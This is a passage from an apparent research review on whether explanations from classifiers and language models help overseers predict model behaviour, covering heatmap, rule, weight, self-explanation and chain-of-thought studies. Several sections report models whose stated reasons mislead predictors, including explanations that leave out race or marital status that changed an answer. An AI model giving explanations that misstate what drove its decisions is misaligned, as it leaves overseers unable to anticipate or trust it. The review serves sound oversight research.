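| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The last column is slightly inflated because it shows the best of six methods, but on each of the first two tasks, three methods were significantly better than no heatmap. No method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues also estimated each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how much the model's output changed. Some of the most faithful methods by this measure were among the least useful in the dog and leaf tasks. The researchers suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. A heatmap that highlights snow makes the rule fairly obvious, but when one highlights a fox's ear, the reader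 still has to work out whether the model relies on the ear's shape, size or something else. Their suggestion is plausible because the highlighted parts of the two categories looked especially alike in the fox task, but the three tasks differed in many other ways.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) reports a study of 43 people with machine-learning experience. In one task, participants judged which of two models was more likely to be right about whether an image contained a train or a bus. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's output. Some saw heatmaps from two standard methods, and others saw an artificial "oracle" heatmap designed to give away the answer to the first task.

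People shown the oracle heatmap chose the right model 76% of the time, compared with 68% for people without heatmaps. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with about six people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Still, 76% is surprisingly low, given that the oracle heatmap showed people the answer.

Heatmaps may even have distracted people. In the blurring task, blurring an image didn't change the model's answer if the model hadn't found a train or bus in the original. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern when they described the model, but only one in eight with standard heatmaps did. The groups were tiny, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that showing people a model's weights seemed to distract them from an apartment's odd layout.

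### How correct does an explanation need to be?

Comparisons of real explanation methods can't easily show whether correctness matters, because the methods also differ in how cluttered their explanations look and how much they highlight. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating both the classifier and its explanations, which let them set the level of correctness exactly.

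Each input was a jagged line of 200 points, most of it random. At a random place, the researchers added a 30-point peak, which made the line class A, or a 30-point valley, which made it class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily spot the added one. A coloured band showed where it was. In the fully correct condition, the band was centred on the right 30 points, with some noise in the colouring. In the other conditions, the researchers moved it sideways so that it overlapped the right region by 85%, 70% or 55%. At 70%, it covered 21 of the right points and nine irrelevant ones beside them.

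The band's position was unrelated to the class, so participants couldn't tell the class from the position alone. They had to discover that a peak under the band meant A and a valley meant B.

Baer and colleagues randomly assigned 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to the four levels. Each person predicted the class of 20 training lines, learning the right answer after each one. They then did the same for 20 test lines without feedback. The band stayed visible throughout. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

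| Correctness of explanation | Average test accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made little further difference. This suggests a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which the explanations are nearly useless. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the true difference could be anything from zero to about 15 points. This comparison matters because Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

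People who saw fully correct explanations averaged 69%, but their scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, which someone guessing would manage about once in 170 attempts. Many of the other 28 did little better than guessing. Among people who saw explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. So less correct explanations mostly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

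Only 12 of the 23 high scorers could name the rule. Nine described something else, such as the line's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, since abstract lines are hard to put into words.

The tight control limits what the experiment can show, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. It used no real model, only a simulated AI that always followed one simple rule. Real attributions may be wrong in ways that moving a band sideways doesn't capture. Every group also saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without one. The group at 55% correctness may have scored near chance because the band gave them no useful information, or because it drew their attention to the wrong place.

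### Feeling able to predict

Overseers' own sense of whether they have understood an explanation seems to be a poor guide to whether they have. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people given fully correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When explanations were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although people did barely better than guessing.

Participants rated the explanations in five ways, including how well they understood the AI. Averaged over the four levels of correctness, none of these ratings correlated above .24 with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With fully correct explanations the correlations were .28 to .43, but among people who scored below 80% they were close to zero. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations usually shrink when the range of scores is narrower. Even so, the ratings did little to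 identify which of the weaker participants had learned something.

Hase and Bansal had found much the same when they asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the model gave its output. People gave the Composite explanation some of the highest ratings, although it hadn't clearly helped them predict the model's output. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between -3 and +5 points, so the ratings may not have shown how much an explanation helped.

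Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item questionnaire that measures how predictable a system feels. They used it with 200 people and a classifier that judges the sentiment of text. Adding explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how accurately people predicted it. When the system was more random, people predicted it less accurately but didn't find it less predictable.

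People who rated the system as more predictable on the questionnaire tended to predict it better, whereas people who trusted it more tended to do worse. Asking overseers whether they can predict a system is probably more useful than asking whether they trust it, but neither question can replace a test of their predictions.

### Rules and weights

Accuracy scores don't show how people use an explanation. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, studied how people use two common forms of explanation, then built a computer simulation of the reader. The target models were small neural networks that used six features to judge either wine quality or whether a mushroom was edible. Participants saw a decision tree or a set of linear weights that imitated the network. Both matched the network's output on 90% of the test cases.

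First, 24 students thought aloud as they worked. Given feature weights, some did rough arithmetic and ignored the small terms, while others judged by eye whether the important features were high or low. Given a decision tree, they followed the branches. The students also had to change one feature to flip the model's decision. Some worked backwards from the explanation, while others repeated an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case.

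The researchers then had 340 people online predict 40 decisions and try to flip 40 more. Some saw the tree, some saw the weights, and a third group saw a random mixture of both. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others, where people had to rely on memory.

People correctly predicted 79% of the mushroom decisions and 75% of the wine decisions when they could see the tree, but only 64% of each when they relied on memory. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

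Neither the tree nor the weights worked better overall. For mushrooms, people who could see the tree scored 79%, compared with 66% for people who could see the weights. For wine, people working from memory scored 72% with the weights and 64% with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that the mushroom data had more non-linear relationships, which a weighted sum captures poorly, and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. The study had no group without explanations.

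Flipping a decision was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with the tree. This seems to be partly because the explanation and the network switched decisions at different points. Suppose a tree approves loans for incomes of at least 40,000, while the model it imitates requires 43,000. The tree will match the model on most applicants, but an overseer who raises an applicant's income to 41,000 won't change the model's decision.

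The simulated reader stores parts of the explanation as memories, which fade unless it uses them often or has used them recently. It learns to choose the strategy with the highest value:

value = chance of being right - (cost of each second × seconds needed)

For wine, the simulated reader took 9.1 seconds to follow the tree and 11.1 seconds to judge the weights by eye. If each second is worth 2 percentage points of accuracy, judging by eye has to be more than 4 points more accurate to justify the extra time. It was slightly more accurate in the simulation, but when both kinds of explanation were available, the simulated reader chose the tree because it was quicker.

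Across 12 conditions, the simulation's average accuracy was typically within 2 points of people's when they predicted the classifier's decisions, and within 5 or 6 points when they tried to flip them. But the researchers had tuned the simulation to each participant's answers in those same trials, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. A harder test would be to predict how well new people do with a new explanation.

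The simulation makes predictions that researchers could test in this way. For wine, people who judge the weights by eye should be right about 73% of the time, compared with 48% for those who do rough arithmetic. For mushrooms, arithmetic should work better, with 63% right compared with 53%. A poor memory should affect people who judge by eye the least. People who try to flip decisions using a tree should fall back on an earlier change in about 43% of cases. If these predictions hold, a designer could teach people the strategy that suits the data before giving them the explanation.

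### Why a faithful explanation can fail

Baer and colleagues note that even their fully correct explanations showed only which part of the line mattered, so participants still had to infer the rule. Many attributions have the same limitation. Suppose an overseer of the points model sees three applicants with recent defaults. The model refused those earning 50,000 and 60,000 and approved the one earning 75,000, and each explanation correctly shows that both income and the default counted. The next applicant also has a default and earns 67,000. The decisions and explanations fit any cut-off between 60,000 and 75,000, so the overseer can't tell whether the model will approve this applicant. Someone who knew the model's rule could predict that it will refuse.

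Readers can also infer the wrong rule. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's decisions from importance scores. One student decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" had a higher importance score than alcohol, and ignored how much of either the wine contained. Another mostly stopped using the scores because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong.

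When the scores also showed which way each feature pushed the decision, all the students who saw them ended up summing the bars. That is a sensible way to get the right answer, but also a form of leakage.

Some readers don't form a rule at all. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 200 participants described only the coloured band, not the line underneath it.

An explanation that describes the model's behaviour across many inputs leaves the reader less to infer. Arora and colleagues gave some participants such an explanation, a list of influential words, and it helped them change BERT's output more than any other explanation tested did. But participants with the list predicted BERT's output no better than those without explanations, perhaps because they had to work out how the words combined.

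## Do explanations help people predict language models?

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, so readers don't have to infer a rule from a heatmap or a list of weights. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it then says that penguins can't fly, that answer is correct, but the explanation misled the reader about what the model would say.

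*Do Models Explain Themselves?* was the first study to test free-form explanations by changing the question. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. They collected an explanation with each answer and had AI models write ten follow-up questions that the explanation seemed likely to answer. Three people then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each follow-up.

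GPT-4 answered that a BLT would be hard to get in Morocco, because it is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it wasn't hard to find.

When an explanation implied an answer, GPT-3.5 gave that answer about 77% of the time and GPT-4 did so 81% to 84% of the time. The rates were similar whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

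The study had no baseline. But the models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so someone who knew the facts and ignored the explanations could have predicted about that share of the follow-up answers. This is only a rough comparison because the follow-ups may have been easier or harder than the originals. The people judging the explanations also agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the mismatches may be due to the judges rather than the models.

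On another task, the models chose which of two replies to a post people would prefer. Precision was higher, at 85% to 93%, although the models were less accurate than on the factual questions. The researchers conclude that easier tasks don't guarantee more precise explanations. But on this task GPT-4 rather than people predicted the models' choices, so the two sets of figures aren't really comparable.

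The study also had people rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent it was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). The researchers warn that training language models on people's approval, as developers often do, may therefore not make a model's explanations any better for predicting what it will do. However, each explanation's precision was measured on only about six follow-ups, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

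### Summaries and medical advice

Many uses of language models, such as summarization, don't involve yes-or-no answers. A reader can't predict the exact wording of a summary, but an explanation might help them predict what it will mention. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into points and checked how many of them appeared in the model's output for a new input. For example, if a model explains that a summary should include the key event, its summary of a new article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics should mention the ceremony.

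Three students checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations for news summaries, and three others checked its explanations for medical suggestions. Of the points suggested by its explanations, 81% to 89% appeared in new summaries, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after answering. Only 51% to 59% appeared in new medical suggestions, even though the new questions contained all the patient details that the explanation had relied on.

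Medical advice can change with one more detail. In an example from the paper, a model might tell someone with occasional chest pain during exercise to warm up properly. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead tell them to stop taking it. An explanation of the first answer does not indicate that the supplement would change the advice.

Measurement problems may also have lowered the medical score. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to split up the explanations, and it split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. For example, it once listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when it was a possible cause. As a check, the researchers gave the model its original explanation and had it follow that explanation when answering the new input. Every point then appeared, which suggests that the medical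 score was low mostly because the model departed from its explanations.

The students never predicted an output themselves, and the study had no comparison without explanations. Almost anyone would expect a news summary to mention the key event, so the explanation may have contributed little to a high score on summaries. The medical result matters more to an overseer, because someone who expected the model to repeat its suggestions would have been wrong about nearly half of them.

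### More confident, but hardly more accurate

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared people's predictions with and without explanations. Its 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. The researchers took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and paired each with seven follow-up questions. In the first round, volunteers saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. In the second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

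| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fact | The possible pet is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a term | A cheetah races a sports car instead of a car | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word of degree | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | France has a president instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
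| Written freely by GPT-4 | No fixed pattern | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | No fixed pattern | 58% | 58% |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | No fixed pattern | 56% | 54% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The researchers conclude that explanations helped, but an overall gain of two percentage points could easily be luck. They report evaluating 100 questions of each kind, but the percentages fit about 50 answers of each kind per round, or 350 per round in total, so the 100 probably includes both rounds. If so, people got 215 answers right without explanations and 222 with them.

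If the answers were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it. Even with 700 answers per round, the standard error would be 2.6 points, more than the gain.

If the same people saw the same questions twice, the margin of error also depends on how many predictions changed in each direction, which the researchers don't report.

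The volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, which improved only slightly, if at all. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence in predicting GPT-4 rose from 3.21 without explanations to 4.38 with them. Some of this increase may have come from practice, since the round with explanations always came second. An overseer who gained confidence in the same way might check fewer outputs without good reason.

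### When an explanation helps or misleads

The researchers picked out four patterns in the volunteers' written reasons for their predictions.

Explanations helped when they contained a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programs that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. A volunteer inferred from this that few American students are guaranteed a lunch, and used that to predict the model's answer.

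Explanations added little when the follow-up question was almost the same as the original, because people already expected the same answer. One volunteer read that the National Zoo in Washington didn't currently house harbor seals, and found that this only supported their earlier guess.

Explanations often didn't show how the model would answer a follow-up question that changed an important condition. In one of the study's questions, GPT-4 said Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley because Oscars have a different shape and weight, are meant to honor acting, and would be damaged by the game. In the follow-up, the Oscars have been modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes one reason but leaves the others, and a reader can't tell from the explanation which reason was decisive. The bank's explanation "income too low" has the same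 problem.

Some explanations included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer, which led volunteers to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For instance, one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that the model would classify police work as dangerous.

The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how often each pattern occurred. Still, the patterns fit the table, which shows that people did worst on questions that reversed an assumption and got 60% of them wrong even with explanations.

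### AI judges on the same task

The researchers also gave the task to two AI judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, using a much larger set of questions. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, far more than the two points for people. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to answer every question.

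GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. Seeing GPT-4's chains of thought raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66% to 81%, with declined questions counted as wrong. It made a guess on 92% of the questions with the explanations and 77% without them. When it did guess, it was right 88% of the time with explanations and 86% without. If it had tossed a coin every time it declined, it would have scored about 85% with explanations and 78% without, a gain of 7 points instead of 15.

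The judges were also poor stand-ins for the volunteers. GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as people on about 60% of the questions both answered, and GPT-4.1 on about 57%, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Two predictors who are right 80% and 63% of the time would agree on about 58% of yes-or-no questions even if their mistakes were unrelated, because both are often right.

### Following a model's reasoning

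Many newer models write long chains of thought before they answer. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found these chains too long, repetitive and badly organized for them to form a coherent mental model. The participants also had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself or branched into another line of reasoning.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's reasoning text influenced what came next. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve 15 grade-school math problems. Then they removed one sentence from the reasoning and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so only the removal could have caused a change. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, they concluded that the original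 had depended on the removed one.

In each question, participants saw the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Removing one of the four would change the target, and participants had to choose which one. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if that sentence were removed.

One problem asks how many meters James runs in a week if he does three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model started to plan what to work out first instead of stating the length of a sprint. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem's numbers.

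Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 of these questions each. They chose correctly 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48% right. Combining people's answers helped only a little. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct 40% of the time.

The average combines very different results for the two models. People were right 38% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 21% of the time on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Something seems to have drawn people towards the wrong sentences in Qwen-3's texts.

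Education and experience with AI made no significant difference. People with a background in science or technology averaged 28% and others 30%, while those who already knew about reasoning texts averaged 29% and those who didn't averaged 30%. Spending longer on a question didn't help either. These results are only limited evidence that expertise doesn't help, because only 12 people were unfamiliar with reasoning texts, and a difference between experts and others is hard to detect when almost everyone scores near chance.

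Levy and colleagues argue that people who can't identify these dependencies can't rely on the text as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. But removing one sentence at a time can miss real dependencies. The model may well use the sentence that restates James's numbers, but when that sentence is removed, it can still get the numbers from the problem. The method tends to pick out sentences that steer what the model writes next, such as an announcement that it will go step by step, over sentences whose information is available elsewhere.

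The problems were also so easy that the models solved all of them. The researchers chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the reasoning, but dependencies may be clearer on harder problems, where a model has to build on its earlier results.

The test also didn't involve predicting answers. Someone who misjudges why the model mentioned the length of a sprint can still predict that it will answer 540 meters by doing the arithmetic. The results are therefore a reason to doubt people's accounts of how a model reasoned, but they don't directly show that reading the reasoning fails to help people predict what it will do.

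Developers could present the reasoning in a clearer format, but they can't choose one just by asking people which they like. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of 50 people, participants found errors better with simpler chains of thought, even though they preferred a different format.

### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

People who set up a chatbot have to predict its general character as well as its individual answers. They usually set it up by writing a system prompt, which is instructions the model receives before any conversation starts. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would give emotional support, then rated how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and humor.

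The researchers compared these ratings with scores calculated from the internal numbers of the model, Llama 3.2 3B. To score empathy, they had the model reply to situations under compassionate instructions and under detached ones, and calculated the average difference in its internal numbers between the two. They then measured how far each participant's prompt shifted those numbers in the compassionate direction.

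People's ratings differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and truthful than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree. The researchers call this an optimism bias. People's ratings still rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, so they had some idea of what their prompts would do but mostly misjudged how strong a trait would be.

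That makes the result depend heavily on the scale. The researchers had to convert ratings from 0 to 10 into the units of the internal scores, and they acknowledge that this may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were. The 15 traits also came from only eight ratings, because some traits, such as honesty and sycophancy, are opposite ends of one scale. And the scores aren't observations of the chatbots' behavior. When the researchers checked them against prompts written to produce set levels of each trait, they matched well for empathy but poorly for making things up.

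About half of the participants then saw the scores in a circular chart before they chatted with their bot. The experiment can't show whether this improved their predictions, because everyone rated the traits only once, before the chart appeared. After the chat, people who had seen the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behavior than the others, and they hadn't revised their prompts more often. But they trusted their chatbots more, with an average of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 5.1. One participant noticed from the chart that the bot wasn't prioritizing honesty, although the prompt had asked for it, and the bot then gave false information. The chart may therefore help some people spot problems, but it could also make overseers less careful, because it raised trust and wasn't shown to improve prediction.

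### Do the results apply to newer models?

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced several times. GPT-4, whose explanations the 28 volunteers read, dates from 2023.

Models may have become better at explaining themselves since then, but a more convincing explanation isn't necessarily a better one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change, and larger models succeeded more often. It also found that one way of prompting made the edits less faithful, even though they looked more like a person's reasoning.

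Recent tests with AI predictors give mixed results. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations help AI predictors predict a model's decisions about records such as patients' data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behavior and mistakes on open-ended prompts and found that the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models, one of them very large, did not help AI predictors. Neither study tested people, but the second result is more worrying because overseers most need to anticipate unusual behavior.

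The findings about people probably carry over to newer models better than the findings about particular models do. Newer models write at least as fluently as GPT-4, and there is no obvious reason to think fluent explanations reassure readers less than they used to. Researchers would learn little from repeating the old tests, however, because current models answer most simple factual questions correctly. A new test would need harder tasks and many cases where the model makes mistakes.

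It would also need many more predictions. To have a good chance of detecting a gain of six points, researchers would need about 1,000 independent predictions with explanations and another 1,000 without. For a gain of two points, they would need about 9,000 of each.

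## What do tests with AI predictors show?

Researchers often use AI models instead of people to make predictions because the models are much faster. In one of the tests below, ten people worked 40 hours each to answer 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes per prompt. Tests with AI predictors are large enough to detect small gains, but they measure how much an explanation helps an AI model, which may differ from how much it helps a person.

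### The first AI predictors

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes using AI predictors to choose which explanations to test on people. Its method, SimEvals, trains a small machine-learning model on the information that study participants would see, including the explanations. If the trained model can't answer the study's questions, the explanations probably don't contain enough information for people either.

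In one test, the AI predictor had to determine whether raising one feature of an input would raise the target model's output. Random guessing would be right about half the time. Chen and colleagues gave the same task to 80 people online, 20 for each row of the table.

| Explanation | Trained predictor | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
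| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

SHAP is another attribution method, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. LIME's local weights suit this question, but a positive SHAP score doesn't mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

The trained predictor correctly identified LIME as the only one of these explanations that would help people. With LIME, though, the predictor was almost never wrong, while people were wrong nearly a third of the time, apparently because some never worked out how to use the weights. Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to shortlist explanations, not to replace studies of people.

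Their method also reproduced Hase and Bansal's ranking for income records, with LIME first, Anchor second and no explanation last. The trained predictor had an advantage in that comparison because, unlike the people in the forward test, it was given the explanation of the decision it was predicting.

A SimEvals predictor needs training for every new task, whereas a language model can read an explanation and make a prediction straight away. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare four explanation methods on 12 safety-related topics, such as power seeking and hiring decisions. Its yes-or-no questions had no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4 couldn't predict the target model's answers just by knowing the truth. For each new question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions and the target model's answers, with or without explanations. It then predicted how likely the target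 model was to answer yes to the new question.

On average, none of the four explanation methods reliably improved predictions. The researchers measured error on a scale where zero is a perfect prediction. For one target model, the error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. On one topic, the second model's own explanations more than doubled the error, from 0.12 to 0.27.

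Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all. They replaced the target model with a simple formula and wrote explanations that they knew to be true. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 to 0.30 with a vague description of the formula, and to 0.16 with its exact weights. So the explanations of the real models were probably at fault. But both of those models were small even for 2023, and the ten example answers may have left little for an explanation to add.

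### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues got a clearly positive result with newer models. They tested 18 target models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Six datasets contain descriptions of people, and the target model had to judge, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five predictor models made about 400,000 pairs of predictions in total, with one prediction in each pair made without the target model's explanation and one with it.

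The predictors couldn't do well just by working out the correct answers, because the target models were often wrong. Qwen 3 32B, for example, averaged 55% accuracy on the six datasets that have correct answers.

The table shows the results for ten of the 18 models. NSG is the share of the largest possible improvement that the explanations achieved.

| Target model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong despite explanation |
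|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 33% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 31% | 6% |
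| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 8% |

Explanations helped with all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%.

Explanations helped partly by making predictors less likely to expect a change that didn't happen. When the target model gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a different answer 17% to 39% of the time without explanations, depending on the predictor, and 12% to 20% of the time with them. If the model explains that it based its diagnosis on chest pain, for instance, a predictor has less reason to expect a different answer when only the patient's age changes.

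Any sensible explanation might have this effect, so Mayne and colleagues also tried swapping in other models' explanations. The NSG was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower with the swapped explanations, depending on the family of models. The drop was statistically significant for all five families, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about that model that other models can't supply. But the swapped explanations still provided about 90% of the benefit. Another capable model could apparently have worked out most of the helpful information from the question and the answer.

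One case shows what the remaining part may consist of. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that an employee was likely to leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized that the employee had joined recently, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The follow-up described an employee with more education who had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when they had the target model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

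### Explanations that mislead every predictor

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures" because the numbers were equal. A reader would expect it to continue whoever was in the way. But when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

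Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. By this measure, about 15% of the smallest Qwen model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6% to 9% for the larger and commercial models in the table. The term may be too strong for some of these cases, because the measure includes those in which the predictors would also have been wrong without the explanation. Still, an overseer who relied on the explanation would probably have made the wrong prediction in these cases, and consulting several AI predictors wouldn't have helped.

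The swerving case might suggest that models hide socially awkward reasons, and some results support this. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictions significantly worse. On one income question, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation didn't mention race or marital status, although its answer changed when those details changed.

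But this doesn't seem to be the usual cause. In the income dataset as a whole, explanations were more likely to be highly misleading when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter to the task.

Very weak models explain themselves poorly, but beyond a modest level of ability, more capable models don't reliably explain themselves better. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose steadily from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest, and the Gemma 3 family showed a similar but less regular trend. Commercial models showed no clear trend, and Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Letting a model reason for longer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little but didn't help GPT-5.2.

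A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to which of its explanations to use. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence in an answer, its explanation raised predictors' accuracy by 17 points, compared with 9 points when it reported medium confidence. The other commercial models showed the same pattern. Across all 18 models, however, high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct than medium-confidence ones.

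### Which kinds of explanation help most?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on one task. Three small language models answered questions about a passage, or replied that the passage didn't contain the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer. Each range covers the three models.

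| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| The most influential word alone | -1 to 1 |
| The attribution rewritten by a language model in fluent prose | 2 |
| The model's reasons, given after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18 to 24 |

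The explanations in the first four rows express attribution scores in words. Giving a single influential word was useless because it lacked context, while giving a whole sentence helped a lot. Rewriting the attribution to read more smoothly removed most of the benefit. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency.

Chains of thought helped most. Both questions are about the same passage, so a chain of thought for one may contain facts that answer the other. That may be why they helped, rather than because they revealed how the model reasons. In the paper's example of a helpful chain of thought, the follow-up question is when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the chain of thought includes the fact that the passage never mentions such an office. This makes it easy to predict the model's reply that the passage has no answer.

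Hong and Roth tested how much of the benefit was specific to each model by giving GPT-5 mini a chain of thought from a model other than the one it was predicting. Llama 3's chains of thought raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24 points when it predicted Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points when it predicted the other two models. Most of the benefit didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation, as in the swapping test by Mayne and colleagues.

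Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking. For all the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought did. The chains of thought averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so useful information may have been harder to find in the chains of thought. The tasks also differed. A chain of thought that repeats facts from a passage helps with another question about that passage, but repeating one patient's details reveals little about how the model will judge the next patient. An overseer therefore can't assume the kind of explanation that works best on one task will work best on another.

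### Training models to be predictable

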